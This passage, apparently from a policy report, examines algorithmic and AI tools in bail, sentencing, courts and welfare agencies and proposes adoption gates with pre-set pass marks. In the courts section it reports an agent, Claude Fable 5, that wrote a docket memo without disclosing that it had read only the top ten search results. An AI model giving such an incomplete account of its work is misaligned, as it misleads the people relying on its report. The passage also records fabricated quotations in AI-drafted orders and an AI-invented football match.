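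Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of one assistant, not of AI in general. Newer models may also write better lessons. But because only some teachers got the assistant, the researchers could detect a loss of interest that the schools might have missed if they had given it to every teacher at once.

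## Courts: risk scores and drafted rulings

Judges in Kentucky have had a score to help them set bail since 1976. It predicts whether a defendant will miss court or get arrested again if released before trial. Courts elsewhere use similar scores at sentencing to predict who will reoffend. Almost all of these tools are checklists that someone could add up by hand, and the judge makes the final decision.

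Legislators and reformers hoped that risk scores would make decisions more consistent and keep low-risk people out of jail. Most states adopted the scores before anyone had measured whether they had these effects. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that by 2019, 28 states used them at sentencing and at least seven more used them in some counties. Stevenson and Doleac describe their study as the first to measure how such scores changed sentencing outcomes, compared with judges working without them.

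### Bail in Kentucky

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, sets out the checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. Defendants got points that placed them in a risk band, and the judge saw only the band. A defendant scored 13, the top of the moderate band, if he was arrested while another case against him was pending (7 points) and had earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). If he also couldn't show that he had enough money to live on, he got a fourteenth point and became high risk.

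To cut the cost of its jails, the state legislature recommended in June 2011 that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants accounted for 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail. Money bail can keep people who can't pay in jail until trial. In 2018 a judge in Fayette County set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

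Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the law. According to a summary by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the pretrial release rate rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

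Judges could already see the bands before June 2011, so the law mainly added a recommendation to information they had. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. Defendants with 13 points got the recommendation, while those with 14 did not. Comparing the two groups would also include the effect of the "high risk" label, so Albright subtracted the gap that existed before the law. Judges had not been using the bands in about a fifth of cases, and the law may have made some of them start. After allowing for that, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in cases near the cutoff.

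Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. A judge's mistake is visible if a freed defendant commits a crime, but not if a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After June 2011, a judge could blame the legislature for a release that went wrong. This is Elish's "moral crumple zone" in reverse, since the machine's recommendation may have shielded the judge from some of the blame.

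In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) estimated the increase across all low- and moderate-risk cases at 10 to 15 percentage points. From a starting point of 32%, that still left judges setting money bail in more than half of the cases where the legislature advised against it. In the same draft, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

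### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, the legislature also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and proposed choosing them with a risk score that did not yet exist. The state's sentencing commission then developed the score from the records of 1,500 offenders, tried an early version in six court circuits and launched a revised one statewide in 2002.

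The pilot was a sensible precaution, but the commission set the cut-off to meet the legislature's target, so that a quarter of the offenders would score below it. "Low risk" therefore meant scoring in the lowest quarter, whatever the offender's actual chance of reoffending.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off, who were recommended for diversion, with those just above it. Defendants just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, although they diverted fewer than half of those recommended for it.

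Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the launch. The overall rate of imprisonment among eligible defendants did not change. Judges jailed more people with high scores and fewer with low ones, which should have reduced crime if the scores added to what judges already knew, but the researchers found no robust evidence that crime fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

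Part of the explanation is age. Young people reoffend more often, so the score counts youth against them, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. The judges' leniency kept the score from having its full effect:

| Outcome | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: defendants released before trial | +4 points | +37 points |
| Virginia: chance of jail or prison for young defendants, relative to older ones | +4 points | +15 points |
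| Virginia: sentence length for young defendants, relative to older ones | +12% | +53% |

Some studies, such as the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, estimate an algorithm's benefits by simulation. When a judge releases a risky 19-year-old, these simulations count a prediction error, even though the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that a teenager should not be in jail. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research probably overestimated both how badly judges predict and how much a tool could help them.

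The score may also have been too weak to help much. Even the best model Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

### Why judges override the scores

These judges do not seem to approve whatever a machine suggests. In a summary of research on judges' resistance to risk tools, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that studies often assume uncritical reliance "with no empirical basis". *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) also found that judges and court staff use the scores unevenly in US pretrial hearings.

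Virginia judges could easily ignore the risk score. They had to explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the score only widened the range of sentences that the guidelines allowed. Judges could disregard a recommendation for diversion without giving a reason.

Public pressure also affects which recommendations judges follow. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions by judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges in that position follow the tool when it recommends the decision voters are least likely to punish.

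Judges who often override an algorithm don't necessarily make good decisions. In one set of US bail courts, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. A court that relies on judges to correct a tool would need to know which of them improve on its decisions.

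### The case for AI in judges' chambers

A language model can do more of a judge's work than a checklist can, because it can read the filings and draft the order. Judges who favour using one cite backlogs and shortages of judges and support staff. Delay itself seriously harms people waiting for custody of a child or for unpaid wages. It hurts people without lawyers most, because they have nobody to chase the case for them.

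Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote a 130-page set of findings in the usual way and later had an AI tool draft findings from the same public documents. He told Bloomberg Government (*Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025) that the parties could have had an answer in two months, including time to check the draft, instead of ten. His estimate comes from a single case, and he already knew the answer when he read the draft, which makes mistakes easier to spot.

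In 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest US trial court, announced a partnership with the start-up Learned Hand, whose AI software drafts orders and the memos that judges read before a hearing. The Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states also use it, according to LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026). In that interview Klapper, the company's founder, said demand for legal services might rise sharply as they get cheaper. If so, AI meant to shorten court queues could lengthen them by bringing more people to court.

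### How two faulty orders reached the docket

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Both judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October.

In New Jersey, an intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for an opinion in June. The opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them. Neals wrote that the intern had acted without permission and had broken the rules of his chambers and the law school. His chambers' ban on generative AI had only been verbal. The draft went onto the docket, the court's public record, before the usual reviews.

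In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile public information from the docket. The resulting order, dated 20 July, misquoted a state law and named people who had nothing to do with the case. Wingate's drafts normally go through several reviews, including a software citation check, but he said this was an early draft that had skipped them, according to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*.

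Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the orders. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Neals put his ban in writing and added a multi-level review. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft independently, with printouts of all the cited cases attached.

Individual misuse explains these cases better than institutional pressure. Neals's court had not adopted ChatGPT for drafting opinions, and his intern broke a rule by using it. Wingate's letter is less clear about whether his clerk had permission. Neither letter mentions a vendor, a target or a wish to look modern. But the judges had an interest in presenting the failures as procedural slips, and a clerk may well have used AI because of a heavy workload.

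The courts as an institution were slow, however, to give judges national guidance on AI, which arrived on 31 July, eleven days after Wingate's order. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for first drafts of some orders, told Bloomberg Government that interns now arrive having learned to write with AI and may assume it is allowed. Wingate's new check would catch a false quotation whether a person or a machine had written it. Neals's ban helps only if people obey it, although his new reviews should catch some errors when they don't.

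### Tests of models as judges

False quotations are easy to check for, but it is harder to test whether a model would decide a case well, because judges disagree about the right answer.

In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago published "Judge AI", which repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used an invented appeal in a war crimes case, and varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done. Posner and Saran tried changing GPT-4o's instructions but could not get it to behave like the judges.

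A 2026 follow-up study tested GPT-5 on a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally prescribed answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so about half the time.

If a judge's job is to apply the law as written, these results favour the models. Someone who thinks Virginia's judges were right to spare teenagers may disagree. The experiments also supplied a short, settled set of facts. A trial judge often has to decide first which witness to believe, and neither experiment tested that.

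In newer tests, AI has analysed legal questions well but has also failed in some odd ways. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a blinded study in which professors of contract law preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in about 75% of comparisons. The professors judged 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one colleague's answers.

Ho and Martin also had a model answer questions from a real appeal about TikTok. On one question, it immediately made arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after the judges pressed for them. But when a question included an invented holding from an earlier case, the model accepted it as real and reasoned from it. When they asked a model to write questions for the judges to put to the lawyers, it gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, whereas judges often use a hearing to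 probe what the parties have avoided. A model that followed the briefs in the same way when drafting rulings would favour whichever side had framed the dispute more cleverly.

In another test, the agent Claude Fable 5 searched a docket of 88,800 public comments on a federal rule and wrote a useful memo in 18 minutes. It had looked at only the top ten results of each search, which a judge reading the memo could not have known.

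### How many judges use AI

Ho and Martin report that more than 60% of the 112 federal judges in a 2026 survey had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. About 20% formally banned AI in their chambers, 18% discouraged it and nearly a quarter had no official policy. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by several points, and judges with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

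The judges were more likely to use AI from legal research companies than general chatbots. A familiar brand is weak evidence of reliability, as it was when hospitals bought Epic's sepsis tool, and the legal companies' products have often done worse than chatbots in tests. An earlier study, which Ho co-wrote, found that leading legal research tools invented or misstated material in 17 to 33% of answers. In August 2026 Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's tool and Claude Fable 5 to compare ten states' laws on open meetings. Claude made mistakes too, but its answer was substantially better for at least seven states.

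State courts vary more. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that most of California's superior courts now have the policies they needed before they could use generative AI. About a dozen of the 51 courts that answered CalMatters' records requests said they were using AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. One Los Angeles judge called the AI clerk "outrageous" and predicted it would erode public confidence in the courts.

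### China's smart courts

American judges mostly choose for themselves whether to use AI, but in China the Supreme People's Court has pushed courts to adopt it. It began promoting "smart courts" in 2016, and in December 2022 it told courts to have a working system of judicial AI by 2025. Chinese courts use software to find similar cases, generate draft judgments and handle some public services automatically. Some also have software that warns when a judge's draft departs from past rulings.

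Accounts differ on what judges must do to reject the system's recommendation. In 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult the AI in every case and explain any rejection in writing. The Supreme People's Court's rules of December 2022 are looser. Under them, AI output is for reference only, the judge remains responsible for the decision, and users can stop using the AI at any time. Local courts run their own software, so practice may be stricter in some places than the national rules.

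As with the Home Office's IPIC tool, having to explain each departure would discourage judges from departing, and a warning that a supervisor can see would discourage them further. The software could then make sentences more consistent without making them more accurate, because it compares each ruling with past ones. If judges in a province have sentenced thieves too harshly for ten years, a judge who starts giving fairer sentences will trigger the warning.

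### How courts have responded

The US guidance of July 2025 is advice to judges and court staff. A letter from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarises it, since the courts declined to release the text. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends that users independently check everything AI produces. It also suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and encourages courts to define which tasks staff may use it for.

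Formal rules have been harder to agree on. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would regulate machine-generated opinions that a party offers as evidence without an expert witness, but not a judge's own use of AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's work on AI rules has since met objections about the burden on litigators and the definition of AI, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

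England and Wales have guidance for individual judges and a separate policy on which tools the courts adopt. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) introduces the guidance, which warns judges about bias, invented material and putting private information into public chatbots. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. That distinction is hard to maintain because summarising a case also requires judgement.

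In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It describes the approach as "cautious but positive" and commits the courts to using AI to support judges, not replace them, with strict safeguards and "robust testing". The court service, HMCTS, had already said it would start small. HMCTS (2026) lists transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation as the uses it is exploring. Much of that is clerical work that staff can check.

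Ho and Martin want US courts to run their own sandbox, a secure system where judges can try several companies' models before anyone relies on them in live cases. Judges would start with public records only, give each model the same question, and compare the answers with ordinary research and known outcomes. The system would record the version of each model. Contracts would stop vendors from keeping the judges' prompts, because an AI company with a case before a court could otherwise learn what the judge was thinking.

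The cost looks manageable. Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. South Korea's Supreme Court has spent more than $7 million developing its own sentencing model. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) has also offered US judges and court staff a smaller sandbox since January 2025. NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) describes it as the product of a consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw, so courts may want a separate place to test Westlaw's AI.

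Trying out a model in a sandbox does not measure its errors, and a judge who has had ten good answers there may trust the eleventh too much. Courts could get better evidence by extending Rodriguez's experiment. Some judges would draft rulings in closed cases with a model and others without one, and a panel that did not know which rulings were drafted with the model would count the mistakes in both sets.

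## Government agencies: benefits, fraud and enforcement

In the best-documented cases, pressure to save money or clear a backlog explains early automation better than a wish to look modern does. Two of the worst failures, in Australia and Michigan, came before language models. Both systems applied fixed rules written by people, so a more capable model following the same rules would have made the same mistakes.

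### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover benefit overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income people had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If the reported income didn't match the tax records and the recipient sent no further evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the year, a method known as income averaging.

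Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. Claimants can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims for the remaining 13 fortnights, with no earnings. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

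| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$600 | 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the system finds a debt of A$5,525, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging can also miss real debts. Suppose a man claims benefits all year, earns A$300 every other fortnight and reports none of it. He is overpaid A$75 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$975. But his average earnings are A$150 a fortnight, which is exactly what he may earn without losing any benefit, so the system finds no debt. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have just changed.

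### What Australian officials knew

Officials can calculate a debt by following rules when they have a full set of payslips, but they have to weigh incomplete evidence when payslips are missing. Robodebt replaced that judgement with an averaging formula. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone.

Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, was struck by how rushed its launch was and how little interest officials took in whether it was legal. In the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she describes public servants obliging ministers on a "quest for savings", and dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The scheme also relied on the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report income, which could justify a penalty.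 Holmes called this "an extraordinary assumption", according to extracts published by Self-Employed Australia.

The launch was therefore premature even by the standards of its time, because officials had a legal warning and could have found the flaw in the method with pencil and paper. The pressure came from promised savings, and there is little sign that officials were copying another country. The scheme had produced bad results and drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging until November 2019.

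Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. Part of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme covers the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings and the cost of running it, trying to repair it and cancelling the debts.

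### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to process unemployment claims. When a claimant's account conflicted with an employer's records, MiDAS could send a questionnaire, find the claimant guilty of fraud and demand repayment without an official reviewing the case. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount. Deciding whether someone has committed fraud is a judgement task, because fraud requires intent to deceive and a mismatch in the records can come from a typing error.

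MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) says this rate applies to findings made by the computer system. In a later review of 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported reversing 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. The two reviews seem to cover different kinds of case, so neither rate should be applied to all 53,633.

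In 72% of those 6,872 reversals, the agency had made the same kind of mistake as Australia. It had averaged a claimant's wages over a three-month quarter, so someone who lost her job in mid-February appeared to be earning wages while claiming benefits in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Before launch, the agency could have checked a small sample of the system's findings against weekly payslips. At an error rate of 93%, about 19 of every 20 would have been wrong. Instead, MiDAS made fraud findings by itself for almost two years, until August 2015. As with Robodebt, saving money seems a likelier motive than status, because Michigan was replacing an old computer system and penalties brought in money. But the evidence about why MiDAS launched when it did is weaker than for Robodebt.

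The state was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote to the state's auditor that in 2022 it had begun replacing MiDAS with a $78 million system.

### A list of veterans' contracts to cancel

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, sent the software engineer Sahil Lavingia to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica (2025) reports that he started on 17 March and wrote an AI tool for the review the next day. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "MUNCHABLE", meaning inessential.

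The tool gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words, with instructions to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. ProPublica obtained the instructions and found that they left important terms undefined. The model flagged one contract even though it had found none of the contract details it was looking for. That contract paid for maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

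The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have noticed the problem, because that many contracts are very unlikely to have the same value. Lavingia says VA staff later corrected these errors.

He blamed the tool's flaws partly on a lack of time and on an old model that the VA had already signed a contract for. A current model could read each contract in full and would probably make far fewer mistakes. But it couldn't tell whether VA staff could take over a contractor's work during a hiring freeze unless somebody gave it that information.

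It is less clear that the VA delegated the decision. Lavingia says that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and the VA says that contracting experts and senior staff were among the reviewers. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had been cancelled, but this doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. There is some reason to doubt that the reviews were thorough, though. Earlier that year, staff who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had only hours to respond, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters.

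Lavingia wrote the tool in a day, so it could not have had a serious test before he used it. The president's deadline determined how fast he worked, and the aim was to cut spending. DOGE responded to some bad results, but ProPublica found that every clarification made because of past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." ProPublica reports that two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

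### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office prepared more carefully before it used a language model in asylum cases. In 2024 it piloted the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which condenses interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and it published the results.

According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. A sample of their decisions did about as well in quality checks as the comparison group's. But specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would have noticed the mistakes.

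Campaigners also cite the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The survey had 26 responses, so this was about six people.

All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. Specialists no longer read every summary first, as they did in the pilot, so the process is now riskier. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models.

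Between April and July, specialists checked 203 summaries. They failed 22% at first, and 30 summaries (15%) also failed a second review, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. These rates are not directly comparable with the pilot's 9% because the criteria changed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that a summary now fails if it is factually inconsistent or useless for getting to know the case. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail on that score alone. Omissions are also the errors a caseworker is least likely to spot by reading only the summary.

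Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in those four months, so specialists checked about 0.3% of them. If the sample was typical and 15% of summaries were unfit for use, that would be about 10,500 summaries. Nobody knows how many contributed to a wrong decision. The Home Office requires caseworkers to read all the evidence, and its spokesperson said the tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

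Illingworth objects that caseworkers saved the 23 minutes on reading transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. That goes slightly too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. The Home Office could settle the question by testing whether caseworkers with a summary still notice important details that appear only in the transcript.

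The Home Office also had evidence that its human decision-making was poor. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, partly blamed managers for concentrating on productivity. He sent his report to the home secretary in March, a month before the tool's full launch. Poor human decisions are a good reason to look for help, but the pilot found that this tool sped up decisions without improving them.

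Even the gain in speed is hard to see so far. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42% since April, compared with the same period in 2025. Staffing and policy changes could explain the fall, so the drop doesn't show that the tool slows people down.

The full launch was premature in one important respect, because the Home Office had not tested how caseworkers would cope with unfiltered summaries. The backlog and the cost of housing asylum seekers in hotels explain the pressure to launch better than concern for status does. Bad results could still change the project. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate, which is planning next year's inspections, has asked Open Rights Group for more information.

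### The football match that never took place

An AI error can also reach an official decision when the institution never chose to use AI for it. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised a local safety group, which recommended banning supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. In a written report, the police said that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but the two clubs had not played each other.

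*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a member of the force told inspectors the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors and a committee of MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he admitted in a letter to MPs that Copilot was the source of the error, according to westmidlands.news.

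The invented match appeared in a report for the safety group's second meeting on 24 October, when the group meant to consider the question afresh. It did not cause the original recommendation, which the group made on 16 October. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, lists seven other inaccurate or exaggerated claims in the report. For example, the police wrote that 5,000 officers had dealt with disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200.

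Cooke blames confirmation bias for the force's exaggerated account of the supporters' behaviour. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, so nobody had properly checked it. Better checking would have caught both the invented match and the human errors.

This looks more like the faulty court orders in New Jersey and Mississippi than a premature launch. Convenience is enough to explain why somebody used a search tool, without status or savings as a motive. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches. An allegation in Derbyshire is closer to delegating judgement. The watchdog is investigating a detective there who allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated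 for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

### Two new tools in autumn 2026

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gives out about $77 billion a year and says it doesn't know how recipients spend it. Its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, wants AI to collect an invoice or contract for every payment a recipient makes. *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (Bracken, 2026) reports that HUD was working towards a launch on 30 September. Deciding that a payment was wasteful requires judgement, unlike the clerical work of collecting invoices.

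Dennis told senators that a pilot with ten recipients was a "great success", but Bracken reports no error rate. Even if none of the ten had problems, the tool could plausibly cause them for up to a quarter of all recipients. Small charities may find it hardest to correct a mistake, because they have few staff to argue with HUD. As of late September, HUD's federal inventory of AI uses had no entry matching the tool, though a source at the agency said an update was under way. Dennis describes the aim as eliminating waste and fraud, so the pressure is again mainly about money, although he also calls the project "very transformational".

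Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is running a live test of a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and the reviews are meant to reduce overpayments. The test results matter because an internal analysis of an earlier DWP model, which looked for fraud in requests for advance payments, showed significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department released the analysis in 2024 after a freedom of information request by the legal charity Public Law Project. It replied that people still made the final decisions.

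A live test is most informative if staff also review claims chosen at random. If they find errors in 200 of 1,000 claims chosen by the model, they need the error rate among random claims to judge that result. A rate of 100 in 1,000 would mean the model doubles the number of errors found, while a rate of 200 would mean it is no better than random selection. The random reviews would also reveal errors that the model tends to miss. DWP would need to publish both rates, broken down by group, and be willing to cancel the model, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model after a pilot.

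### How errors stayed hidden

People can challenge a decision only if they know about it in time. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the state had not properly notified people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal before the deadline (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that British asylum applicants don't learn that AI has summarised their interviews, and can't see or correct the summary. An applicant would be best placed to notice if the summary left out an arrest or a threat.

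Robodebt and MiDAS also reversed the burden of proof. An Australian who disputed an averaged debt had to find payslips that could be several years old, sometimes from an employer that no longer existed. Michigan's later review put the burden back on the state. The agency overturned findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. It often had trouble getting these records from employers, and claimants would have needed the same records to prove their innocence.

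When few people can appeal, a system that is often wrong can look accurate. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 debts and 4,000 are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly charged appeals, and 80% of them win, the agency sees 320 reversals. An official could then say that only 3.2% of debts had proved wrong, when 40% were. A low number of complaints from staff can be just as misleading. Illingworth reports that the Home Office's inbox for problems with asylum summaries received seven reports in four months, while specialists found 30 unfit summaries in a sample of 203.

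Even successful appeals may not expose the underlying fault. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal against them to a higher level, where decisions were published. The department could therefore cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method on others.

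Officials who have publicly defended a system also have a reason not to look for its errors. Holmes found that Stuart Robert, one of the ministers responsible for Robodebt, had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", the Goulburn Post reports. The former head of his department testified that he at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. Robert says he worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down.

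## How to design an adoption gate

An official who has already defended a system in public will find it hard to stop, so an institution should settle what would stop it before anyone has results to defend. An adoption gate is a decision point that a system may pass only by meeting conditions fixed in advance. For disability claims, a full gate would have nine stages:

1. Describe the task and the people it could harm.
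2. Measure the human baseline.
3. Fix the pass mark and the stop rule.
4. Test the tool on past local cases.
5. Run it in shadow on live cases.
6. Release it for a limited number of cases, chosen at random if possible.
7. Decide whether to adopt it.
8. Monitor its results.
9. Let the approval expire, and repeat the test when the model changes.

Nine stages make sense when a mistake can cost someone their income, but they would be far too many for a program that transcribes meetings. A bad tool should fail at one of the early stages, before it affects any claims.

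### Conditions to fix before the test

The office should describe the tool's task in terms it can check, such as "recommends award or refusal on new disability claims, for a caseworker to confirm". "Helps staff process claims" describes almost any office software, and no test could refute it. The office should also list who would suffer from mistakes, and ask some of them what worries them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that safeguards such as a right of appeal only slightly raise benefit recipients' trust in AI. The study behind it calls for vulnerable groups to take part in developing these systems.

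An institution has to measure how often its staff make wrong decisions before it sets the pass mark for an AI system. A limit of 10% wrong decisions is lenient if caseworkers get 5% wrong and strict if they get 20% wrong.

The pass mark is what the tool must achieve to reach the next stage, and the stop rule defines which results would pause or end the project. The benefits office might require the tool to make fewer wrong decisions than its caseworkers while refusing the same share of claims. It might also require the tool to refuse fewer than 2% of claimants who clearly can't work. Serious errors need their own limit because a tool could make fewer mistakes overall but worse ones.

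If the director sees the results before setting the standard, she can choose one that the tool already meets. For example, a tool that does badly overall may do well on claims about back pain, and a director who has promised an April launch may then decide that back pain was always the main problem.

### How many cases the test needs

To check the 2% limit, the office draws claims at random from people who clearly can't work and counts how many the tool would refuse. If the tool's true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ claims would be $0.98^n$. The office wants that chance to be at most 5%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation for a perfect result:

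$$0.98^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

So 149 claims without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 2%.

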